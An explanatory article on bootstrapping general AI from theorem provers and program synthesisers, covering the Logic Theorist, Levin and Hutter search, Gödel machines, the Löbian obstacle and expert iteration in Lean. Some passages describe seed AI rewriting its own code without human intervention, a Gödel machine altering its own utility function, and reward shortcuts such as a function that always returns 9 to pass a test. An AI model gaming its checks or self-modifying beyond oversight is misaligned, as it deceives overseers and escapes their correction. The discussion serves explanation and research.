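# Bootstrapping machine intelligence from a strong theorem prover or automatic programmer

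## What the proposal says and what it requires

Bootstrapping from a theorem prover or an automatic programmer is a proposed way to build more capable artificial intelligence (AI). It starts with a system that is strong in one narrow field, either finding proofs or writing programs. A machine can check the answers in both fields, so the system can use computing time to produce verified work without a person checking it. The proposal is that this work, or the skill that produced it, can make the system more intelligent in general.

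McAllester (2020), in the lecture slides *AGI*, explains the computing term "bootstrapping" through the history of programming languages. Programmers wrote the first programs in binary machine code. They then wrote an assembler (a translator from readable instructions into that code) in binary, an interpreter for the early language Fortran in assembler, and eventually a Fortran compiler in Fortran. Each tool made the next one easier to write. The analogy is limited because people designed all of these tools, and a compiler that compiles its own source code produces the same compiler. The proposal needs a loop in which a system produces a better one without a person supplying the improvement.

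### Provers, proof assistants and program writers

A theorem prover is a system that finds proofs of statements it receives. Quanta Magazine's *How Close Are Computers to Automating Mathematical Reasoning?*, an article from 2020, compares the traditional kind to a program that looks for a route from Miami to Seattle by searching the cities along every road out of Miami. A proof assistant does a different job. It is software, such as Lean or Isabelle, in which people write statements and proofs as code, and a small core program called the kernel checks each step against the rules of logic. Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

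```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) :
    p ∧ q → q ∧ p :=
  fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first two lines state that for any propositions p and q, if "p and q" holds, then "q and p" holds. The third line proves this by splitting h, the evidence for "p and q", into its two halves and putting them together in the opposite order. If the author forgets to swap the halves, the kernel rejects the proof because it gives evidence for p where the statement requires evidence for q.

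Human checking is much less dependable on long arguments. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson completed a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the best way to stack spheres. Twelve mathematicians analysed it for years and said they were 99% certain it was correct. Quanta Magazine reports Hales as saying that he and Ferguson found hundreds of errors in the original proof when they checked it by computer.

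An automatic programmer, or program synthesiser, writes a working program from a description, examples or tests. Given a request for a function that returns the largest number in a list, it might produce the first five lines below. The last line is the test.

```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = numbers[0]
    for n in numbers:
        best = max(best, n)
    return best

assert largest([3, 9, 4]) == 9
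```

The test runs the function on one list and compares the result with 9. This is a far weaker check than Lean's kernel provides, because the kernel checks a proof that holds for every p and q, while a test covers only the cases somebody wrote down. A function that ignored its input and always returned 9 would pass. The five lines above work on any list with a number in it but crash on an empty one, which the test doesn't reveal.

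With both checkers, checking a result usually takes little computation, but finding one is hard. *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* (Dean and Naibo, 2024) points out that for many sets of axioms strong enough for ordinary mathematics, no algorithm can decide, for every statement, whether it follows from the axioms. A systematic search through all possible proofs will reach a proof if one exists, but will run forever if none does. Verifying a finished proof requires no such unbounded search. Dean and Naibo conclude that open mathematical questions will remain difficult for computers for essentially the same reason they are difficult for people. This limit doesn't rule out the bootstrapping proposal, which needs a prover that keeps getting better but not one that can settle every statement.

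### Language models and their training

Most of the provers and automatic programmers now under discussion are language models. A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values that computes how likely each possible next word or word fragment is, given the text so far. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. Lean proofs and Python programs are also text, so the same model can write them.

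In pretraining, engineers run a language model over an enormous body of text, mostly human writing and code, and adjust its numerical parameters until it predicts well what comes next. The resulting model is called the base model, and a later training loop starts from it.

That later loop is often reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model attempts a task many times, some procedure scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. When a checker computes the score, for example by testing whether the kernel accepts a proof or a program passes its tests, this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Expert iteration is a simpler, related method. The model generates many attempts, the checker selects the correct ones, and the model is trained on those as it would be on ordinary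 text. The process then repeats.

Because a model picks its words partly at random, it may fail a problem on one attempt and solve it on the next. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 1%, a hundred attempts include a success about 63% of the time. So training can raise pass@1 a great deal without enabling the model to solve any problem that the base model couldn't have solved with enough tries. Better results after training can mean that the model has gained a new ability or that an old one has become more dependable, and telling which requires at least measuring pass@k at large k.

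### Two routes from a narrow skill to a general one

On the data route, the verified output becomes training material. A prover writes proofs, the kernel rejects the wrong ones, and the rest train either the prover itself or a broader model that also answers questions about chemistry or contract law. Proponents hope the model will learn general habits from the proofs, such as splitting a problem into parts or abandoning a failed approach, and apply them in fields where the theorems themselves are of little use.

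On the self-application route, people use the system to improve the programs it is built from. An AI system consists largely of the code that trains the model and the scaffold, which is the code around the model (tools, prompts, memory, control flow) that turns it into an agent able to carry out tasks. A good enough automatic programmer could improve both. A prover could in principle also prove that a change to its own code is beneficial before making it, as in a theoretical design called the Gödel machine.

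The best-known label for the self-application route is "seed AI", a term coined by Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Seed AI*, an entry on the AI and rationality discussion site LessWrong, describes a general AI that starts from minimal intelligence and improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human intervention. The attraction is that such a system can, in theory, alter things a conventional learning system has to leave alone, as Thorisson and colleagues (2009) point out in *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming*. They add that a system becomes more flexible, but also less stable and harder to analyse, as it can reprogram more levels of itself.

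The two routes can succeed or fail separately. Training data from proofs might improve a model's reasoning about medicine even if that model could never do AI research. A system might also become very good at AI engineering and build a broadly capable successor, even if its own skill never extended beyond code. Some proposals combine the two routes. *Yet another safe oracle AI proposal*, a forum post, describes growing a self-improving seed AI on problems whose answers a machine can check efficiently, such as proof search and writing software to a specification.

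### Where the idea comes from

The belief that finding proofs is close to thinking is as old as AI research. In December 1955, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon conceived the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in elementary logic. They described its design the following summer in *The Logic Theory Machine* (Newell and Simon, 1956). According to the National Academies Press memoir *Allen Newell*, people usually regard the program as the birth of the field.

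Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) give the fullest account of how the program behaved in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*. They gave it the axioms of *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Whitehead and Russell had derived mathematics from logic, and then the first 52 theorems of its second chapter in order. The program stored each theorem it proved and could use it in later proofs. It proved 38 of the 52, about half of them in less than a minute each. They then erased those results and presented Theorem 2.12 on its own. The program had proved this theorem in about ten seconds with the earlier theorems in memory, but it found no proof without them. After they restored one earlier theorem, 2.03, it found a proof in fifteen minutes.

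The theorems this program proved already made further proofs possible, but storing more of them could also slow it down. Theorem 2.48 took about 45 minutes with all the prior theorems in memory and about 15 with only the axioms and one other theorem, because the fuller memory led to so many dead ends. Newell and colleagues describe the program as mainly a performer with few learning mechanisms, so it accumulated theorems without becoming much better at searching.

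They were more interested in what the program implied about people. It used heuristics, rules of thumb for picking out promising steps, to prove in minutes theorems that would have taken their main exhaustive method hundreds or even thousands of years. Like a human solver, it also depended on hints and on the order of the problems. They therefore offered it as a theory of human problem solving, while acknowledging that the similarities they had found were only qualitative.

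Simon went further in public. In a 1957 lecture written with Newell (recounted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020), he announced that the world now had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He expected them to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind within "a visible future". The published lecture, as Dean and Naibo quote it, also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. In 1996, a computer proof settled the Robbins problem about Boolean algebras, and newspapers greeted the result in such terms.

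A more careful version of the idea survived that disappointment. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1976) hypothesised that a physical system for storing and manipulating symbols has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action, and they traced the hypothesis back to the formalisation of logic. If they were right, a theorem prover and a general intelligence consist of the same kind of machinery, but it does not follow that one grows into the other. They claimed only that people can organise a large enough symbol system to show general intelligence, and people would still have to do all of that organising.

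The self-application route goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so by definition such a machine could design better machines. Those could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits Good with the basic argument that later writers developed. A theorem prover is better than people only at proving theorems, so anyone who starts Good's argument from a prover has to show that this one ability is enough. Good himself did not start from a prover. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and thought its designers would need to understand more about the human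 brain or human thought.

Interest in the idea revived when neural networks became able to write mathematics that a program could check. Quanta Magazine describes two early trials. Josef Urban's group in Prague trained a network that proposed more than 50,000 new formulas and passed them to an automatic prover, but tens of thousands were duplicates, and Urban said the more interesting ones could not yet be proved. At Google, Christian Szegedy's group asked a language model to produce theorems, and about 13% of the thousands it produced were both provable and new. That same year, Szegedy (2020) argued in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* that a system that learned to translate ordinary mathematics into checkable form could acquire general-purpose reasoning. Training language models against checkers has since become common practice, so researchers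 can now measure what was once speculation.

### Five claims the proposal needs

1. The checker gives a reliable signal. A loop that trains on whatever passes will also train on mistakes that pass. With programs the risk is the function that always returns 9, since training for reward favours any shortcut that is easier to hit upon than the real solution. With proofs the weak point is usually the statement. The kernel can certify a flawless proof of a theorem that fails to express what its author meant.

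2. Training on accepted answers makes the system stronger. This is less obvious than it looks, because the system wrote those answers and so could already produce them at least occasionally. The gain has to come from making rare successes frequent, which brings slightly harder problems within reach for the next round. A fair test sets the trained model against the untrained one with an equal budget of computing time, spent on extra attempts.

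3. Problems do not run out. In one sense they cannot: Dean and Naibo observe that mathematical language can express infinitely many statements, so infinitely many will always lack a proof or refutation. But a problem that the system always solves teaches it next to nothing, and so does one that it never solves. Useful problems lie in between, and as the system improves that region moves. Some person or program has to keep finding statements there, and preferably statements that are worth proving.

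4. The gain spreads beyond proofs and code. A diagnosis or a legal argument has no kernel to check it, so the loop cannot run on such work directly. Improvement there has to arrive by transfer, meaning improvement on tasks unlike those in training. Without transfer the data route ends in a very good prover.

5. The system can apply its skill to itself. A test suite can show that a new piece of training code runs, but whether the code yields a better model is something only an experiment can settle, often a slow and expensive one. There is also a difference between a system that gets better and one that gets better at getting better. Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey that has not yet gone through peer review, reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for gains that strengthen the capacity to produce further gains, and hold that repeated optimisation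 alone does not establish it. In their reading of the evidence, existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce the next ones. Unrestricted or reliably accelerating improvement remains unproven.

The data route depends on the checker, the training loop, the supply of problems and transfer. The self-application route can work without transfer from proofs to medicine, but it needs the fifth claim to hold in full. People often cite evidence for one claim in support of another. A record score on competition problems in Lean is good evidence that training on verified proofs works, but almost no evidence that the system has become better at judging business plans or could design its own replacement.

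A participant in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, an online conversation about AI risk, objects that theorem proving and programming, if "good" in a full sense, are already "a hair's breadth away" from artificial general intelligence (AGI). If so, anyone who has the prover has nearly finished, and bootstrapping explains little about how to reach AGI. A defender can answer that chess programs far outplay every human and can do nothing else, so great strength in a checkable field need not bring general intelligence. The comparison with chess is weaker for provers made from language models, because these start with considerable general ability from their base model.

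## Why an ideal prover would be enough in theory

The view that a fully capable theorem prover is already close to general intelligence can be stated mathematically. An ideal prover would quickly find a proof of any statement that has a reasonably short one. People could use it to answer questions, make plans, write programs, speed up known methods and learn from examples, because each of these tasks can be expressed as a statement to prove. Nobody has such a prover, but comparing real provers with this ideal shows where they fall short.

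### Questions, plans and programs as theorems

In *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, Green (1969) used one prover, QA3, in several of these ways. QA3 worked by resolution, which assumes that a statement is false and combines that assumption with the axioms until it reaches a contradiction. Green extended resolution to keep track of the objects in a proof, so when QA3 proved that something with a given property exists, it could also print an example.

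That is enough to answer simple questions. If a user asks where a box is, QA3 tries to prove that the box is at some place x, and the proof gives the value of x. Green reported in *Theorem-Proving by Resolution as a Basis for Question-Answering Systems* that QA3 compared favourably with several other general question-answering systems.

Planning works the same way once the axioms describe actions. Suppose a box starts at point b in state s₁, and a robot can push it from b to c and from c to d. To get a plan, the user asks QA3 to prove that there is a state in which the box is at d. The proof supplies this state:

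push(box, c, d, push(box, b, c, s₁))

It can be read from the inside out as a plan to push the box from b to c and then from c to d. QA3 used the same method to solve the "Monkey and Bananas" puzzle, in which a monkey has to push a box under some hanging bananas, climb onto it and reach up. QA3 found this plan after generating 28 logical clauses.

Green then turned to programs. Let R(x, y) mean that list y is a sorted version of list x. A prover can use this one relation for four jobs.

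| Job | Statement to prove | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Check an answer | R(a, b) | Yes or no |
| Carry out a computation | There is an x with R(a, x) | The sorted version of list a |
| Verify a program g | For every x, R(x, g(x)) | Yes, or a list that g fails to sort |
| Write a program | For every x there is a y with R(x, y) | A program that computes y from x |

The last job depends on the proof being constructive, which means that it produces the thing it shows to exist. A constructive proof that every list has a sorted version must contain a method for sorting any list. Logicians call the general link between proofs and programs the Curry–Howard correspondence, and Lean is built on it:

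```lean
def bigger (n : Nat) : {m : Nat // m > n} :=
  ⟨n + 1, Nat.lt_succ_self n⟩
```

The first line states that for every natural number n there is a number m greater than n. The second line proves it by giving n + 1 and using the standard lemma that n is less than n + 1. These lines are also a program that, given 5 for example, returns 6 and a proof that 6 is greater than 5.

A proof that isn't constructive may be useless as a plan. In one of Green's examples, action i takes a machine from its starting point to either b or c, but the axioms don't determine which. Action j leads from b to the goal, and action k leads there from c. QA3 could prove that the goal was reachable, but its answer was "i then j, or i then k", which gives no way to choose between j and k. Green then added axioms for testing the machine's position and for choosing between two actions. With these, the answer became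 a usable program: do i, then do j if the machine is at b and k otherwise.

QA3 wrote a correct program for putting two numbers in order. Sorting a list of any length was harder because the program has to call itself, and at first QA3 failed to find such a program in a reasonable time. It succeeded after Green reformulated the axioms. The program relied on a separate function for merging one number into a sorted list. Green had specified that function himself, so he had done an important part of the design before the proof search began.

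### Searching through every program

Leonid Levin's universal search, from 1973, needs a fast way to test an answer, such as multiplying two proposed factors to see whether they give the right number, but it needs no axioms. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) explains that the search runs all possible programs in parallel and gives a program of l bits a share 2^(−l) of the computing time, so each extra bit halves the share. The search tests whatever the programs print and stops at the first correct answer.

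A computer can divide its time among infinitely many programs. It gives program 1 every second step, program 2 every second step of those left over, and so on. The programs then run in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4 and so on, and each eventually gets as many steps as it needs.

If some program of l bits can solve the problem in t steps, including the time to test its answer, Levin search takes at most about 2^l × t steps, and nobody has to know which program it is. But for a 100-bit program that needs 1,000 steps, the search may take about 10^33 steps, since 2^100 is about 1.3 × 10^30. A computer that performs 10^18 steps a second would need about 40 million years. A 100-bit program is only as long as about a dozen characters of ordinary text, while the five-line Python function for finding the largest number in a list takes more than 800 bits.

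By the same formula, making the target program ten bits shorter reduces the number of steps about as much as making it run 1,000 times faster. Earlier successes could therefore matter a great deal. Suppose a system has already found useful subroutines that let it write the same 100-bit program in 40 bits. The number of steps drops to about 10^15, which the same computer performs in a thousandth of a second.

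In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) describes a search method that uses stored solutions in this way. It spends half its time on candidates that build on the most recent success and the other half on fresh ones. If the stored solutions are no help, they slow the search by only a limited factor. A fuller memory could also slow the Logic Theorist, but without such a limit.

Levin search can check a single answer, but not whether a program gives the right answer on every input. Someone who wants a faster general method for multiplying matrices needs to know that it always works, and a proof is the natural way to show this.

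### Searching through every proof

Hutter's algorithm starts from a program p\* that may be very slow, or from a formal description of what to compute. It looks for proofs that some other program does the same job faster. In the restatement given in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017), a problem counts as well-defined if its solutions have formal proofs of correctness and time limits that are provable and quick to compute. Given an input x, the algorithm runs three processes at once:

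1. With 10% of the computing time, it goes through all proofs in a formal system in order of length. Whenever a proof shows that a program p computes the same function as p\* and never takes longer than t_p(x) steps, it adds p and its time limit to a list.
2. With another 10%, it works out the time limits on the list for the actual input and keeps track of the smallest.
3. With the remaining 80%, it runs the program that has the smallest limit so far. It allows 1 step, then 2, then 4, doubling each time and changing to a better program when one turns up, until a program finishes.

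Hutter proves that the total time satisfies

time(x) ≤ 5 · t_p(x) + d_p · time_{t_p}(x) + c_p

Here time_{t_p}(x) is the time needed to compute the time limit t_p(x), and it is often very short. The constants d_p and c_p depend on the program p but not on the input. The bound holds for every program that provably solves the problem within a provable time limit, including programs nobody has discovered yet. If the time limit is quick to compute, the algorithm is at most about five times slower than the best such program on large enough inputs.

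For example, the schoolbook method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ steps, and a known method takes a number of steps proportional to n^2.81. Nobody knew whether a method existed that takes a number of steps proportional to n² log n. Hutter points out that if one does exist, and the required proofs exist too, his algorithm already runs at that speed on large matrices.

The constant c_p makes the algorithm impractical, and Hutter calls his bounds on the constants "tremendous". c_p contains the factor 2^(l+1), where l is the length of the relevant proof in bits, because the first process may have to go through every shorter proof before it gets there. For a proof of only 1,000 bits, the constant exceeds 10^302. The algorithm has to do this work only once if it remembers its place between inputs, but no computer could do it even once.

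He suggests that more elaborate theorem provers could replace the brute-force listing and make the constants smaller. This is where the theory comes closest to the bootstrapping proposal. Searching for proofs takes more computation than any other part of a general problem solver, so a better prover would make the whole solver faster.

### Rewriting the prover itself

Hutter's algorithm can find faster programs for a task, but its own proof search never changes. Green had earlier written a logical description of his prover's strategy and noted that this made it conceivable for the prover to modify that strategy, although such problems were far beyond QA3. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a full theoretical design for a prover that can modify its own strategy.

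The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. Its axioms describe the hardware, all of the initial software, the costs of its actions, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, which is a formula that scores how well the machine does over its remaining life. The proof searcher generates possible replacement programs together with proofs about them. Before it runs a replacement, it must prove a theorem of this form for some time t₁:

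utility of switching to the new program at t₁ > utility of continuing with the current program at t₁

After that, the new program may rewrite any of the machine's software, including the proof searcher. It might change only how the machine divides its time between acting and searching for proofs. It might add theorems to the axioms to save work later. It could even change the utility function, but only if the change scores higher under the old one. Schmidhuber imagines a machine with a 100-year lifetime that proves it should spend ten of those years building faster hardware.

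He also proves that each such rewrite is "globally optimal" in a particular sense. Keeping the current program includes continuing to search for better replacements, so the machine can prove that it should switch now only if switching beats waiting for anything the search might find later. If the axioms are consistent, this rules out a hasty switch that more searching would have avoided. The new program may still not be the best possible, because the axioms may be too weak to prove the benefit of a far better one.

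A provable improvement does not necessarily make the machine more intelligent. If the environment rewards only repeating one simple action as fast as possible, the machine may prove that it should delete most of its own software, including its proof searcher.

Schmidhuber presents the Gödel machine as a way to avoid the huge constants in Levin's and Hutter's methods, which he says are typically far above 10^1000. The machine can in principle prove that a faster proof searcher is worth having and then install it. But its initial searcher, itself a form of Levin search over programs that write proofs, must first find a proof that justifies a useful rewrite. Unless that proof is very easy to find, this initial search faces the same huge constants.

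### What a fast prover could learn

Unlike the earlier arguments, which give a slow proof search enough time, an argument from complexity theory starts with a fast search. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" that quickly. Whether P equals NP is an open question, though most specialists believe it does not.

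Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols is an NP problem, because a computer can check a proposed proof quickly. If P equalled NP, a computer could also decide quickly whether such a proof exists. It could then build the proof one symbol at a time, trying each possible next symbol and checking whether any valid proof within the length limit begins with the symbols chosen so far followed by that one. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, a proof 10,000 symbols long would take at most 500,000 such checks.

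The same method would find patterns in data. Suppose somebody has 70,000 emails, each labeled as spam or not spam. Deciding whether a circuit of at most s logic gates can label all of them correctly is also an NP problem, because checking a circuit only requires running it on the emails. A computer could therefore find the smallest circuit that fits the labels.

A small circuit that fits many examples is very likely to work on new ones. A bad circuit, one that mislabels more than 1% of emails, has a chance of less than 0.99^70,000, or about 3 × 10^(−306), of labelling 70,000 randomly chosen emails correctly. Fewer than 2^1001 circuits, or about 2 × 10^301, can be described in at most 1,000 bits. The chance that even one bad circuit of that size fits all the examples is therefore below one in 10,000. If the computer finds a circuit this small that fits, it has almost certainly learned something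 general about spam, as long as future emails come from the same source as the examples.

An ideal prover could do this too. Its user would ask it to prove that a small fitting circuit exists, and would then extract the circuit from the proof, as Green extracted plans from his. Finding short proofs is as hard as any problem in NP, so if a prover always found them in polynomial time, P would equal NP.

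This is also a reason to doubt that anyone will build an ideal prover. A cipher's secret key is a short piece of information that fits the known pairs of plain and encrypted messages, so a fast method for finding the simplest fit would break the ciphers in common use. A polynomial-time method can also be impractical. One that takes n^100 steps needs 10^100 steps when n is ten.

### Does the difficulty of proof rule out the proposal?

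Dean and Naibo think open questions will stay difficult for computers. They base this view on treating the settling of such questions as a single problem with infinitely many cases, and on assuming that the problem's classification in computability and complexity theory is at least a rough measure of how hard the work is in practice. No algorithm can settle every statement, and these assumptions let them apply that result to the everyday work of finding proofs.

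Dean and Naibo consider three successes that seem to count against their view. An automated prover settled the Robbins problem, a constraint-solving program settled a question about Pythagorean triples, and a language model working with other software improved a known result about cap sets, a topic in combinatorics. They describe all three as forms of brute-force search, in which a program generates candidates and tests them. They add that each result has a simple logical form, in that it is true if some finite object passes a check.

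Dean and Naibo's argument still leaves room for a prover that keeps improving. Limits on what any algorithm can decide concern the hardest cases, and they apply to people as much as to machines, yet mathematicians prove new theorems every year. Dean and Naibo list the link between a statement's logical complexity and the difficulty of discovering its proof as under-explored. Calling a method brute force also doesn't settle how much good guidance can shorten its search. In the Levin search example, stored subroutines worth 60 bits cut the search time from 40 million years to a thousandth of a second, and the system was still generating and testing candidates.

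### Goals and benefits that resist proof

All these designs require somebody to state the goal formally. Hutter writes that for poorly specified problems his theorem "does not help at all". His algorithm can't work on a request to write a moving novel or run a school well, because such a request contains no formal statement to prove.

Even tasks that are easy to describe can be hard to put into axioms. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves discs between three pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Several people tried to state this puzzle for the theorem prover QA3, and many of their attempts led to no solution. With a good formulation, QA3 easily solved the three-disc version, keeping only 25 of the 98 clauses it generated.

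Green met a further difficulty with a real robot. An axiom could state where a box would end up after a push, but the box slipped, the floor was uneven, and the robot might knock the box into something else. He proposed that the robot look at the result of each push and plan again from there. The proof shows that a plan would work in the world the axioms describe, and the robot has to correct for differences from the real world by observing it.

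Schmidhuber replies that axioms can describe uncertainty. A Gödel machine can reason about probabilities and expected scores, as researchers do when they prove theorems about learning methods in random environments. This answers the complaint that proof requires certainty about the world, but the designers still have to specify the goal and choose which probabilities to assume.

Proofs of benefit raise a similar problem. Engineers who change a neural network's design usually have no proof that the new version will learn better, so they train it to find out. A Gödel machine that required a proof of improvement would have to ignore such changes, even useful ones. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore benefits it can't prove, but says that people can't do much in those cases either. The history of engineering suggests otherwise, since people often adopt improvements based on trials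 alone.

He gives a better answer elsewhere in the paper. The machine might prove that running an experiment has a higher expected score than not running it, and then use the result, without first proving that the new design works. But it would need axioms about how likely various designs are to work and what an experiment shows about them, so much of the work would shift from the prover to whoever writes the axioms.

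A further objection is that, by Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide non-trivial questions about what arbitrary programs compute. On an extreme reading, this means a machine could prove only trivial improvements. Schmidhuber replies that the theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine will meet only a limited number of events in its lifetime. It may also be easy to prove that some changes are useful, such as one that takes almost no time to make and doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. It is not known how many valuable rewrites are this easy to prove.

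### Trusting a successor that uses the same proofs

Even with a clear goal and unlimited computing time, a system that relies on proof has trouble approving a successor like itself. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes an agent that builds similar or slightly better versions of itself, which then do the same. If all of them use the same axioms, the original can trust its descendants only by proving that whatever they conclude is true. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed why this fails in simple cases and called the problem the Löbian obstacle.

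The name comes from Löb's theorem. Let T be a formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. The theorem states that if T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ", then T can already prove φ. So if T is consistent, it can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. For example, if it could prove "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it could also prove that 0 = 1.

Suppose agent A takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. A is considering building a faster agent B that follows the same rule.

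1. A can prove that B will act only if T proves the action safe.
2. To approve B, A must also prove that if T proves an action safe, then the action really is safe.
3. By Löb's theorem, A can prove this only for actions that T already proves safe.

A would have to prove in advance that each of B's possible actions is safe. But the reason for building B was that it could find proofs that A can't.

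A could approve a successor that uses a weaker formal system, because a strong system can often prove that a weaker one is reliable. Each generation would then be able to prove less than the one before, which is the opposite of what self-improvement requires.

Hutter's algorithm has a related limitation, an observation he credits to Peter van Emde Boas. Hutter can prove from outside the algorithm's proof system that the algorithm gives correct answers, but the system itself can't, because such a proof would also establish that the system is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out for any consistent system of the relevant kind. The algorithm would therefore never add itself to its list of proven programs.

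The obstacle applies when designers demand complete proof, and they can relax that demand. They might keep a small part of the system fixed, such as the proof checker and the goal, and let everything else improve. The system could then no longer rewrite every part of itself, an ability that set the Gödel machine apart from earlier designs. Schmidhuber also considers a machine that proves only that a statement holds with some probability. He notes that a prediction with a probability below one need not cause a contradiction when it turns out wrong, so this version avoids some consistency problems. Avoiding them doesn't by itself show that a successor is likely to be safe.

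A system can also keep the changes that work without requiring proof. Schmidhuber had earlier built learning programs that did this using what he calls the success-story algorithm. At certain points, a self-modifying program checks whether reward has accumulated faster since each surviving change than before it, and undoes the changes that fail. Through self-modification alone, these programs learned a complex task in which they could observe only part of their surroundings. Schmidhuber considers the method much less powerful in theory than a Gödel machine, because past reward doesn't guarantee that a change was the best available or will keep helping. But it runs on ordinary computers. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, likewise uses tests instead of proof for coding agents that edit their own code.

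## How a prover learns from its own verified proofs

Engineers give a working prover a large set of statements without proofs. The prover uses expert iteration or reinforcement learning to learn from the proofs that the checker accepts. After each update, it tries the statements again and proves some that it couldn't prove before. It doesn't need to prove in advance that a change will improve it.

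The model can write a whole proof at once or work one step at a time. In Lean a step is usually a tactic, a command that changes the list of open goals. Here is the earlier theorem about "p and q" again, this time with tactics:

```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The first tactic assumes "p and q" and names the evidence h. The second splits the goal "q and p" into two goals, q and p, and the last two tactics close them. A step-by-step prover reads the open goals and proposes a tactic, and Lean either rejects it or returns the new goals. This proof gives four training examples, each pairing a list of goals with a tactic that worked on it.

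### Expert iteration

Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever built GPT-f, an early language-model prover for the Metamath proof system. In *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (2020), they stressed the importance of pretraining and of repeatedly training a value function, which estimates how promising an unfinished proof is.

Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, then ran the full loop in Lean with a model of 774 million parameters. In outline, their algorithm is:

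```text
M0 = base model, already trained on human-written Lean proofs
M1 = M0, trained further on a first batch of its own proofs
for k = 1, 2, 3, ...
    search for proofs of every statement with Mk
    keep the proofs that Lean accepts
    pool them with all earlier proofs and remove duplicate steps
    M(k+1) = M0, trained on the pool and the human-written proofs
```

Every round starts again from M0, so progress accumulates in the pool of proofs. Goals that a successful search visits but fails to prove become negative examples for the value function.

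The human-written proofs came from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Polu and colleagues ran eight rounds on about 25,000 Mathlib statements, searching once for a proof of each statement per round. The success rate on Mathlib statements outside the training set rose from 56.3% to 62.6%. The early rounds helped little on miniF2F, a collection of competition problems written in Lean, but the later rounds helped more.

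The researchers also tried the loop on computer-generated inequalities and on a set of problems selected by people. When the statements varied enough in difficulty, the model proved easier ones first and then progressively harder ones, without being given proofs of any of them.

### Learning from a binary reward

Reinforcement learning can do the same job in many small updates. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model writes proof y when given statement x. Let the reward R(y) be 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't. The average reward is then p, the model's success rate on that statement. The policy gradient gives the direction in which to change the model's parameters to raise p:

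gradient of p = average over attempts y of R(y) × gradient of log π(y | x)

Rejected attempts have a reward of 0, so they contribute nothing to the average, and the update reduces to the ordinary training step on the accepted proofs. In this simplest form, the method amounts to expert iteration with a fresh batch of attempts for every update.

Most systems also learn from failures by comparing each reward with an average. Suppose two of eight attempts pass, so the average reward is 0.25. Each success then gets a score, called the advantage, of +0.75, and each failure gets −0.25. The update makes the successful proofs more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all eight attempts pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore kept a problem only if one to five of its eight attempts succeeded.

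ByteDance's AI4Math group uses a reward of +1 for a verified proof and −1 for anything else in *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), and limits how far each update can go. Let A be the advantage of one token (a word or word fragment), and let r be its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. The training algorithm maximises the average of

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) × A)

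The clip function keeps r between the two limits. If ε_high is 0.2, for example, raising a successful token's probability more than 20% above what it was when the model generated it doesn't increase the objective any further. This limits how much a few lucky proofs can change the model.

### Problems within reach

A binary reward gives no credit for a proof that almost works, so the loop needs the prover to succeed at least occasionally. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which falls quickly toward zero as problems get harder and p shrinks.

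| Chance p that one attempt succeeds | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | More than 99.99% |
| 0.001 | 63% |
| 0.0001 | 9.5% |
| 0.000001 | 0.1% |

Suppose the training set contains 10,000 statements and the model makes 1,000 attempts at each. If every attempt has a probability of 0.001 of producing a proof, these ten million attempts produce about 10,000 proofs. If the probability is one in a million, they produce about ten, which leaves the loop with almost nothing to train on. If a proof needs an idea that the model never writes down, the probability is effectively zero and no practical number of attempts will help.

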